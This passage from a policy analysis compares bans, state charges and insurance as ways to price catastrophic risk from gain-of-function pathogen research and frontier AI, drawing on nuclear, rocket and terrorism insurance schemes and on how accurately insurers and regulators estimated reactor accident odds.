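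The ban applies to research on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the return of an extinct pathogen. Research that merely might produce such an outcome goes to the new federal review body, which aims to make a recommendation within ninety days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

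These are serious powers, but nobody has to calculate an expected number of deaths. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that an outcome counts as "potential" if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The researcher and the institution also write the risk-benefit assessment themselves, although the reason for having a state assessor was to get an independent one.

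The ban does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. GAO has called for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories. As of December 2025, the government had not created such a body.

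### Tests and reports for frontier AI

Governments have also built some capacity to assess frontier AI. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. It tests how well leading models can help with cyberattacks or with making biological and chemical weapons, and whether users can get around the safeguards. The American equivalent, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, runs similar tests. Both began by testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, without the power to block a release.

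The European Union's AI Act puts most of the work on the developer. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. European officials can demand information, run their own evaluations and restrict a model's sale. They can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, but they can't fine a company that complies, however dangerous its model.

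California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This definition is closer to the language of expected harm than the other schemes are, but the law does not require a probability estimate or impose a charge.

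A capability test measures something like Gryphon's relative risk. It can show that a model helps an amateur get further with a pathogen than a search engine does. To calculate expected harm, an assessor would also have to estimate how many people would try, how many of them would succeed without the model, and how many people would die. The institutes' tests don't provide these estimates, but the institutes are a more natural place to develop them than an insurance company. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about whether insurers would reward careful AI companies strengthen the case for keeping this expertise in government.

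### A price or a ban

For the most dangerous experiments, a charge would have nearly the same effect as a ban, because few grant panels would add $164 million a year to the cost of a flu project. The two differ more for less dangerous experiments. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat. A charge for a tuberculosis experiment would probably be small, and the work could continue. The same article quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, as saying that the new policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

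Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), two former members of the biosecurity board, give examples of why a rule should consider an experiment's importance. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, they suggest that learning whether a particular wild virus could adapt to mammals might justify a dangerous experiment, while giving HIV a new way to spread would not. A grant panel facing a charge could make that distinction.

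A ban is safer than a charge when the estimate of expected harm might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the true expected harm is $8.2 billion and the assessor charges $3.3 million, the experiment goes ahead with official approval. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding opponent of the bird flu experiments, welcomes both the new prohibitions and the individual review of unclear cases, since no list can anticipate everything biologists might try (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The state could use both tools, banning work above a certain level of expected harm and charging for the rest.

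### Who would do the sums, and who would get the money

Few people understand both dangerous viruses and risk assessment, and many of those who do are virologists whose own work the state would be assessing. Pielke raises this problem for insurers, but it also applies to officials. The state can at least train and pay assessors who have no laboratory of their own, and Farquhar and colleagues hope that a permanent scheme would build up a core of them. These assessors would still face political pressure over the size of the charge, and unlike insurers, they would have no financial reason to resist it.

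Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open who should receive the money. They think it would naturally go to the public health and disaster agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic, and that some of it could pay for the assessments. The laboratory's incentive to be careful is the same wherever the money goes. It is harder to decide whose deaths the charge should include. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If the deaths in the example pandemic were spread evenly across the world's population, an American assessor who counted only American deaths would cut the charge from $100 million to $4 million. An assessor who answers to voters may feel some pressure to do this, because the other 96% of the victims cannot vote in American elections.

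### Research that moves abroad

A charge in one country could drive dangerous work to another with weaker rules, and a pandemic that started there would still reach the country that imposed the charge. Suppose ten laboratories each pose one unit of risk. After a charge, eight halve their risk and two move somewhere with worse containment, where each becomes five times as dangerous. The total rises from 10 units to 14. If only one had moved and the other nine had halved their risk, the total would have fallen to 9.5. In this example, the charge increases total risk if more than a ninth of the laboratories leave.

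Farquhar and colleagues doubt that much research would move abroad, because researchers want to work in the best laboratories. This is plausible for senior scientists with established teams, but less so for private companies. A government that funds research can also attach conditions to the money it spends abroad. The 2026 US policy bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires foreign institutions elsewhere to meet American safety standards. But those conditions don't affect work that other governments fund, and Imperiale and Casadevall point out that most microbiology happens outside the United States. A ban is more likely than a charge to drive research abroad, because a laboratory can pay a charge and stay.

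### Paying to endanger other people

Some critics will object that a charge lets a laboratory buy permission to risk other people's lives. Klotz observes that no ethics board for research on human subjects would approve a project expected to kill 16.4 people a year, and a payment to the treasury does not obviously make such a project acceptable. The people at risk have not agreed to it, and most will never receive any of the money.

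One reply is that laboratories already impose the risk and pay nothing for it, so a charge would at least discourage them. Another is that societies routinely accept expected deaths from activities such as road building, where nobody can ask each future victim for consent. The comparison is imperfect, because road users also benefit from the roads and the number of deaths is fairly predictable. In Klotz's calculation, 16.4 expected deaths a year means a tiny chance of killing 91 million people, and a person could reasonably accept the risk under the first description and reject it under the second.

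The state can meet part of the objection by setting a limit on risk that nobody can pay to exceed. American nuclear regulators adopted such a goal in 1986, saying that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. A similar limit for pathogen research would need an absolute estimate of risk, which Gryphon could not provide. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is too much, which Ritterson and Casagrande recall the gain-of-function debate never settled.

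## The case for dividing the work between insurers and the state

As a compromise, insurers could cover accidents up to a limit, with their own money at stake, and the state could take responsibility for everything above it. Several industries already work roughly this way. For this research, though, almost all of the expected harm lies above any limit that insurers would accept, so how well the compromise works depends heavily on how the state handles its part.

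### How much insurers could pay

Reinsurers insure the insurers, and their total capital worldwide is a fair guide to what the industry could pay in a terrible year. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026) puts that capital at a record $688 billion, including $147 billion from outside investors. The broker Aon puts it at $800 billion at the end of June, according to Reinsurance News.

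Trout cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. All the world's reinsurance capital, by Aon's figure, would have covered 4% or 5% of that. No court would hold a laboratory liable for every loss, such as a restaurant's lost bookings, but even a tenth of the total is twice the world's reinsurance capital.

Reinsurers also could not commit all their capital to one kind of disaster, because the same capital backs their hurricane and earthquake coverage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that volatile losses use up more of this capacity, since an insurer must hold a larger buffer against them. A company that insures a million cars knows roughly what it will pay next year, whereas a company that promises $1 billion if a laboratory starts a pandemic will almost certainly pay nothing but must still be able to pay the full amount.

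In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the boundary between insurers and the state at losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. They think a catastrophe of that size would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. They consider larger catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, almost impossible to insure without the state.

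### What AI companies can buy in 2026

The existing market for AI cover is far smaller than tens of billions. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

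Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that much of the American industry uses, published a set of optional exclusions in July 2025. One of them removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI under a company's general liability policy (Carrier Management, 2026). By the end of July 2026, a firm that sells insurance had found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force (Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These are counts of filings, so they don't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

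Coverage for AI losses also depends on how a policy is worded. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that an exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI output could catch claims in which AI played only an incidental part. Some new AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which is a problem for anyone who uses a large language model.

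Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Silent cover is no use to a scheme that reads premiums as estimates of harm, because the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. Marsh nevertheless told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes, though Marsh is the largest insurance broker and earns its income by arranging cover for clients.

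Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised the same problem when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, the filing warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that risks fill nearly a third of this one. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence, but the reinsurers' own figures support it. The possible lack of expertise is more interesting than the lack of capacity, because more capital would not fix it.

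### What a cap does to the price

A liability cap is a legal limit on what the responsible party must pay for one accident. Insurers want one because they need to know the most they could owe. The cap also changes what the premium measures. The flu laboratory in the first example has a one in a million chance each year of starting a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage, so its expected harm is $100 million a year. If the law caps its liability at $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is:

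1/1,000,000 × $1 billion = $1,000 a year

A $1,000 premium is one hundred-thousandth of the expected harm. A grant panel that saw $1,000 for insurance in the laboratory's budget would conclude that the work was practically safe.

Dividing the $1,000 premium by the cap still gives the insurer's estimate of the probability of a pandemic, one in a million. A government could multiply that by its own estimate of the damage and charge the laboratory the remaining $99,999,000. Each side would then estimate what it is better placed to know. An underwriter can visit the laboratory and judge how carefully it works. The number of people a pandemic would kill depends little on the laboratory's management, so a public body could estimate it once for all laboratories that handle similar viruses.

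Real premiums are harder to interpret because they also cover smaller accidents. Suppose the laboratory also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a local outbreak that costs $100 million. This adds $10,000 to the expected payout, for a total of $11,000. If the government divided that total by the cap, it would get a probability of 11 in a million and charge $1.1 billion, eleven times the correct amount. It could avoid this mistake by asking for a separate price for the top slice of the cover, from $900 million to $1 billion. Only the pandemic reaches that slice, so its price before costs and profit is $100 a year, which again implies a probability of one in a million. But the government can't tell from any price for cover below $1 billion whether a pandemic would cost $2 billion or $100 trillion, since the insurer pays the same either way.

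Insurers' premiums also reflect much besides the probability of a claim. Trout puts the usual price of cyber insurance at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. Even at the lowest of those rates, the laboratory's $1 billion policy would cost $500,000 a year, or 500 times the expected payout. Insurers told him that catastrophic AI cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit. If that price reflected only probability, it would imply a full claim every ten to seventeen years, but much of it presumably pays for idle capital and for the insurer's ignorance of the risk. To work out a one in a million probability from such a price, the government would have to see the insurer's risk model, and it could then use the model instead of the premium.

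### Whether a high cap weakens the motive for safety

Trout accepts that capping liability creates moral hazard, but he expects the effect to be small if the cap is high. He thinks insurers and their clients would take few extra precautions if they were also liable for damage above a certain level. He cites no evidence for this. Whether it is true depends on what those precautions cost and which accidents they would prevent.

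Splitting the assessment between insurers and the state works well for the animal-disease laboratory. Better drains and filters cost its owner $500,000 a year and take $1 million off the premium for covering the full $2 billion of damage. If cover is capped at $1.5 billion, the saving is $750,000, so the owner still buys them. The saving no longer exceeds the cost once the cap falls to $1 billion.

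The claim fails for the flu laboratory. The containment upgrade in the first example cost $20 million a year and prevented $50 million of expected harm. Under a $1 billion cap, halving the chance of a pandemic saves the laboratory $500 a year. The cap would have to be $40 trillion before the upgrade paid for itself, and no insurer could write a policy that large.

Capped insurance does even less to encourage precautions that limit the damage after something goes wrong. If researchers could weaken their virus so that a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage instead of $100 trillion, the public's expected loss would fall by $90 million a year. The premium wouldn't change, because either pandemic would use up the whole policy.

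In Trout's defence, an insurer with billions at stake can insist on a precaution whatever it does to the premium. The high rates for unfamiliar risks also make safety more valuable to the client than the expected payout suggests. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost an AI company $120 million to $200 million a year. If good security halved that, the company would save $60 million to $100 million a year, which would pay for a lot of security. But the insurer would have to recognise good security and pass on the saving, and insurers charge those rates because they don't yet understand the technology. So Trout's claim is reasonable for cheap precautions and for those that prevent both moderate and enormous accidents. Expensive precautions that matter only in the worst cases need a rule or a charge from the state.

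### The three layers of nuclear insurance

American nuclear power has divided the work since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. According to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*, Congress wanted to make money available for victims and to remove an obstacle to private investment, because companies feared the claims that could follow a catastrophic accident.

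The owner of a nuclear power plant first buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool whose engineers inspect the plants. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or roughly $15 billion in all. With the first $500 million and a possible 5% surcharge, the total for one accident is about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owners pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than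 six years. Each reactor's share is the same regardless of how safe the reactor is.

The law ends the industry's liability at $16.3 billion and commits Congress only to decide whether victims need more, without specifying a source for the money. Writers on the subject usually describe the government as the third layer, though the law creates no fund for that layer.

The insurers judge how likely each site is to produce claims on the first $500 million. The NRC judges whether a reactor is safe enough to run, and Congress sets the amounts. Nobody charges the owner for the expected harm above the cap. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics call this a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims get an assured source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

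The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very bad accident is. An accident at one reactor that did $100 billion of damage would leave nearly $84 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million each year, the annual subsidy is about $84,000 per reactor, a small fraction of the premium. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.4 million, several times the premium. Losses on this scale are realistic. The 2011 Fukushima accident, in which three reactors released radiation, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

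Under the rules for reactors below 100 megawatts, the state does more of the assessment. The NRC requires between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, using a formula that includes the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby. The government pays claims above that insurance, up to a total of $560 million. The formula is crude, but officials use it to estimate the possible damage, and an insurer then sets the premium.

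### Rockets

Before an American company launches a rocket under licence, the Federal Aviation Administration calculates the "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this is the largest loss that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The company must be able to cover that amount, normally through insurance, up to a legal maximum of $500 million. Insurers set the premium. If claims exceed the required cover, the government may pay the excess up to a further limit, provided Congress approves the money.

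Suppose the FAA finds that a launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage, a 1 in a million chance of doing $80 million and a 1 in 50 million chance of doing $1 billion. The FAA ignores the last of these because it is so unlikely, so the company needs $80 million of cover. The three accidents contribute $1,000, $80 and $20 to the expected harm, so the one the FAA ignores accounts for less than 2% of the total.

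The FAA's probability threshold works for rockets because a falling rocket can do only limited damage. A laboratory with a 1 in 20 million chance each year of starting a $100 trillion pandemic would fall below that threshold, yet its expected harm would be $5 million a year. Any agency that used the FAA's method for pathogens would need to remove the threshold, or set it so low that the required cover would far exceed what any insurer sells.

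### Terrorism

The United States created its terrorism insurance programme as a rescue, after insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues recount that these exclusions halted large construction projects and grounded airlines, because many loans required the borrower to be insured. They estimate that the attacks cost the economy about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. They attribute most of that cost to fear rather than to the destruction itself, and say that the insurers' withdrawal made things worse.

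Congress responded in 2002 with a backstop, a government promise to cover losses above what private insurance pays. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the cost of a large attack. Under the terms that applied from 2020, an insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The programme covers up to $100 billion of losses a year.

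The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, although it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. So no official has to estimate the chance of an attack, and the government's share of the risk gives property owners no indication of whether their buildings are likely targets. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, which they say has earned the government a modest net income. But the terrorism programme did bring insurers back, and a legislature facing airport closures will probably care more about restoring cover than about how the risk is priced.

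### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout wants Congress to act before such a crisis. In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, he compares two laws that would require AI companies to have insurance. The first, which he rejects, would make many businesses carry perhaps $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms. Several insurers would compete to sell it, and they would make only a modest effort to assess the risk, wait to learn more from claims, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure.

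His preferred law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. These companies would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or harm from the widespread use of AI agents. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Captives that insure only their parent company would not count, because they would do whatever the parent wanted. Alphabet could easily pay a $2 billion claim, so the requirement is meant mainly to bring in an outsider who inspects the company and can refuse to insure it, rather than to guarantee payment.

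Nobody sells such a policy. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a steep price, and that somewhere past $500 million no cover would be available. He proposes pushing the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Mutuals return any surplus to their members, so premiums should be lower, and the companies could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators do. If the companies could not agree, the government would force the insurance industry to cover them jointly through a pool, which would cost the companies more. He thinks a mutual would also do more to prevent accidents, since its members would share the gains from its safety research.

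The nuclear precedent fits AI less well if only a few companies share the losses. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by contributing $158 million per reactor. If five AI companies formed a mutual, each would have to contribute $3 billion to match that, or $20 billion to cover a loss of $100 billion. They would also be poor insurance for one another, because a disaster caused by one would probably hurt the others' revenue and share prices just when they had to pay.

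### Bonds and backstops above the mutual

Most of the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues concerns ordinary businesses that use AI agents. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer these businesses policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they shared data on incidents and agreed on standards. For catastrophes caused by frontier models, they sketch a layered system in which private insurers and a mutual provide the first layers of cover and the government provides the top one.

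Catastrophe bonds could form part of the tower. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who put their money in a trust and receive high interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Suppose investors invest $100 million and want 8 percentage points a year more than a safe bond pays. The insurer pays $8 million a year for $100 million of cover, and the investors evidently think the yearly chance of losing everything is below 8%.

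Some people hope that such bonds would reveal how dangerous the market believes AI to be. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because outside investors know much less than the developers do and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. Investors do have the money, since catastrophe bond sales in 2026 have matched the record pace of 2025, according to Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026). Yet these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. They also appeal to investors partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe could well bring share prices down too, so investors would probably want higher interest.

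For the top layer of losses, the authors want the government to promise its help in advance and ask for something in return, such as premiums or compliance with security requirements. They also suggest that it could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. This is a sensible way to share the assessment as well as the losses. The state would contribute evidence that no private company can collect, and insurers, with their own money at risk, would use it to set prices. Somebody would still have to decide how much a summary score can reveal without helping an attacker.

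Both proposals come from people with something to gain. Trout's co-authors on the 2026 report include two founders of his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. A law that forced AI companies to buy insurance would create customers for such firms. The report's estimate that poor insurance could cost the American economy $200 billion over a decade comes from the Underwriting Company itself. The co-authors also include academics and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout is presented as endorsing every claim. These interests don't make the reasoning wrong, but they make the arguments that go against them more persuasive, such as the admission that private insurers cannot cover the worst cases.

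### Objections to dividing the work

The most serious objection is that the state has the harder task. Two billion dollars is about 0.01% of what Covid-19 cost the United States. If the government charges nothing for losses above the insurers' limit, it repeats the nuclear power subsidy on a larger scale. If it does charge, it needs to know the probability and cost of the worst accidents, and Gryphon Scientific could not provide reliable figures for these in flu research. Trout says that a well-designed backstop could work like a tax on harms too large to insure, but that a badly designed one would create severe moral hazard. He leaves the design to later research. He suggests that prediction markets might one day help the government set the premium, but does not think they are ready.

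A forced pool would also remove one of the better arguments for using insurers. Pielke wanted policymakers to treat an insurer's refusal as a sign that an experiment was too dangerous. An insurer that must cover every developer cannot refuse, though it could still set a very high price. Trout wants the pool so that AI development does not stop merely because nobody will sell a policy, but a government that trusted the insurers' judgement might let it stop.

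Some critics worry that effective private oversight would leave governments without the skill to do the job themselves. Trout replies that private and public oversight can support each other. Private regulators work harder when they expect the government to step in if they fail, and insurers sometimes develop a safety measure that the state later makes compulsory, as happened with airbags. But a government backstop makes the worry more pressing, because a government that has agreed to pay for the largest losses needs people who can tell whether the insurer covering the smaller ones is doing its job.

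Insurers might also lobby to weaken liability, since that would save them money without making anyone safer. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and that a study of American liability reforms found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But those reforms involved many industries and millions of potential claimants, while a law about five AI companies and a disaster that has not happened yet would have few organised victims to defend it.

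For pathogen research, insurers would account for only a small share of the money in any version of the scheme. If 100 laboratories formed a mutual and each could somehow contribute as much as a reactor owner, they would have $15.8 billion, less than 0.02% of the damage from the pandemic in the example. Nearly all of the $100 million charge would have to come from a state assessment. An insurer could add regular visits from someone who knows how often the filters fail and who loses money by misjudging the risk.

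## Who has estimated rare disasters more accurately

Nobody can yet compare how accurately insurers and governments estimate the risk of laboratory pandemics, because insurers have no working market in them and the Gryphon assessment produced no dependable absolute figure for the risk. Nuclear power does allow a comparison. In the 1970s the American government published odds for reactor accidents while insurers were charging premiums for liability cover against them, and in 1979 there was an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

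### How the government arrived at 1 in 20,000

The first official estimate of the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was little more than a guess. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for Congress that a reactor which lost its coolant, its emergency cooling and its containment could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million a year for each reactor. The Commission admitted that nobody knew the real figure or ever would.

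The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine, a government official, led the three-year, $3 million study. By the NRC's own account, some officials wanted to use it to prove that reactors were safe.

No commercial reactor cooled by ordinary water, the usual American type, had ever melted down, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the odds by counting past accidents. It calculated them from the odds of smaller failures. The team started with events that could cause an accident, such as a burst pipe, and followed each through a series of branches, such as whether the emergency cooling started and whether the containment building held. It estimated the probabilities using fault trees, the method Gryphon later used for laboratories.

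Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency cooling pumps is enough to cool the reactor, and each fails to start one time in 10. The chance of a core melt by this route is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The team added up many such routes and estimated the chance of any core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) reports that the team was 90% confident that the true figure lay within a factor of five of this, between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The team also expected most core melts to do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

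Such a calculation can go wrong if both pumps depend on the same cables. One fire can then stop them together, and the chance of losing both may be much higher than 1 in 100. In 1975, a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama closed a reactor for well over a year. The analyst has to think of every such connection. The economist William Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, points out that nobody can be sure they have listed every route to an accident, and that each one left out makes the total too low.

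The team also had little data on how often parts failed, but its summary stated the low odds with great confidence. After critics attacked the calculations, the NRC arranged an outside review in 1977 and later withdrew the study as an official document.

### How to read odds from a premium

Insurers never published odds, but Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, found a way to infer them from insurance prices. He presented the method in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant.

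Insurers charged less for each additional million dollars of liability cover, because large claims are rarer than small ones. Above $40 million, they charged $1,000 a year per million. Denenberg assumed that expenses took 42% of this, which left $580 for claims. An insurer that collects $580 a year towards a possible $1 million payment breaks even if the chance of paying is:

$580 / $1,000,000 = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700

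Wood applied the same method to the cheaper layers of cover.

| Layer of cover | Yearly premium per $1 million | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 530 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,060 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

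Insurers may never have believed these numbers. The premium shows just that they accepted a bet that would pay off only if the chance of a claim was lower than the figure in the last column. Wood compares the method to inferring how people feel about road safety from whether they wear seat belts.

### The test in 1979

American reactors had run for a total of about 500 reactor-years when part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped, and the insurers settled the public's damage claims for $25 million. Premiums for the layer of coverage from $21 million to $40 million, which includes that amount, implied odds of 1 in 1,060. The official study estimated that an accident that costly would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years.

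If the official figure was right, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was:

1 − e^(−500/33,000) = 1.5%

The same formula gives 38% for the insurers' figure. An accident that early was therefore unsurprising if the insurers were right, but very surprising if the government was right. Wood concluded that the insurers had been wrong by a factor of two and the government by a factor of about 66.

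Wood's numbers cast some doubt on the idea that the insurers did better because their own money was at stake. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, had published rough corrections to the official study that raised its expected damage about sixtyfold. Wood thought the accident supported the group even more strongly than it supported the insurers. The group had no money at stake, but it had a strong motive to look for mistakes. It could search the study's detailed calculation for them, whereas nobody could have checked an insurer's premium in the same way.

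### Two more comparisons

In a study for the NRC, Chernick and colleagues estimated accident risk from 1981 premiums. They distrusted the prices of individual layers of cover, which Denenberg had used, because reactor owners had to buy all the available liability cover and insurers had little reason to price each layer carefully. They used the whole premium instead, adjusted for expenses, interest and refunds. Premiums for both liability and plant damage implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, with estimates ranging from 1 in 200 to 1 in 750.

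They also did the reverse calculation, from risk to premium. If a core melt has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year and always costs the insurers the full $160 million of liability cover, the expected payment is $8,000 a year. Allowing for smaller claims and expenses raises the premium to about $12,700. The actual premium averaged $380,000, 30 times as much.

*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell 1987) found a similar gap. The average premium had reached $800,000. If expenses took 60% of it, $320,000 was left for claims. The premium schedule implied an average loss of $35 million in an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the legal term for a serious release of radiation that harms the public. Dividing $320,000 by $35 million gives a 0.9% yearly chance of such an accident. The NRC had by then raised its own estimate of the chance of a core melt from 0.005% to 0.03%, so the insurers'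 figure was still 30 times higher. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that insurers saw much more danger than the regulator did, were extremely expensive to run, or both.

### What else a premium contains

Expenses alone can't explain the thirtyfold gap between the official odds and those implied by the 1981 premiums. For the official odds to fit those premiums, the insurers would have had to expect to pay out only about 2% of their income in claims. Part of the premium was effectively a deposit, and in 1983 American Nuclear Insurers refunded 37% of what it had collected in 1973, but a refund of that size is also too small to explain the gap.

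Insurers could also have added a large margin for uncertainty, though Chernick and colleagues saw little need for one. In 1980 the worst single accident would have cost the insurers $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The rest was about 4% of a year's profits for the large American insurers that Chernick and colleagues examined. But the insurers sold nuclear cover jointly, so a reactor owner who thought the margin too high could not switch to a competitor. American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that sells the liability cover today.

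A more basic problem with Denenberg's figure of 1 in 1,700 is that it may reflect a minimum price rather than the insurers' estimate of the risk. The manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. If so, insurers would have charged $1,000 whether they thought the chance of a claim was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million, and no premium could have implied a chance as low as the government's 1 in 20,000. The layer of cover that Three Mile Island reached cost more than the minimum, so Wood's figure of 1 in 1,060 is better evidence.

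Insurers in Denenberg's time would not sell more than $95 million of cover, so their premiums can't be used to estimate the risk of the worst accidents. A state would most want a second opinion on those accidents. The insurers' refusal to sell more cover is as hard to interpret as a refusal to insure a laboratory. Wood notes that it could mean an infinite price or only fear of a single large loss.

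The comparisons also mix different events. The official study estimated how often reactor cores would melt and how much harm the radiation would do. Insurers pay for whatever the public can claim, and Chernick and colleagues suspected that the $25 million settlement included costs the study had not tried to count. Part of the government's error may therefore have been in estimating claims, not reactor accidents. An assessor who sets a charge needs to estimate both correctly, but a mistake about claims is much easier to correct.

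Finally, one accident is weak evidence. A single accident in 500 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. That makes an estimate of 1 in 33,000 look doubtful, but it can't show whether 1 in 400 or 1 in 1,700 is more accurate.

### The reactor record since then

Trout cites the 1 in 400 figure as evidence that insurers estimated the risk accurately in advance, and adds that a 1992 government study found their estimates closer to the accident record than the official ones. But Chernick and colleagues derived the 1 in 400 figure from 1981 premiums. By then the insurers knew about Three Mile Island, and anyone could have estimated the risk from one accident in 517 reactor-years. Only the premiums that Denenberg used were set before the accident.

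The record is also much longer now. Around 100 American reactors have run in most years since 1981, which brings the total to roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and no other has melted down. One core melt in 5,000 reactor-years changes the result:

| Estimate | Implied rate | Compared with 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 premiums, for an accident as costly as Three Mile Island | 1 in 1,060 | 5 times too high |
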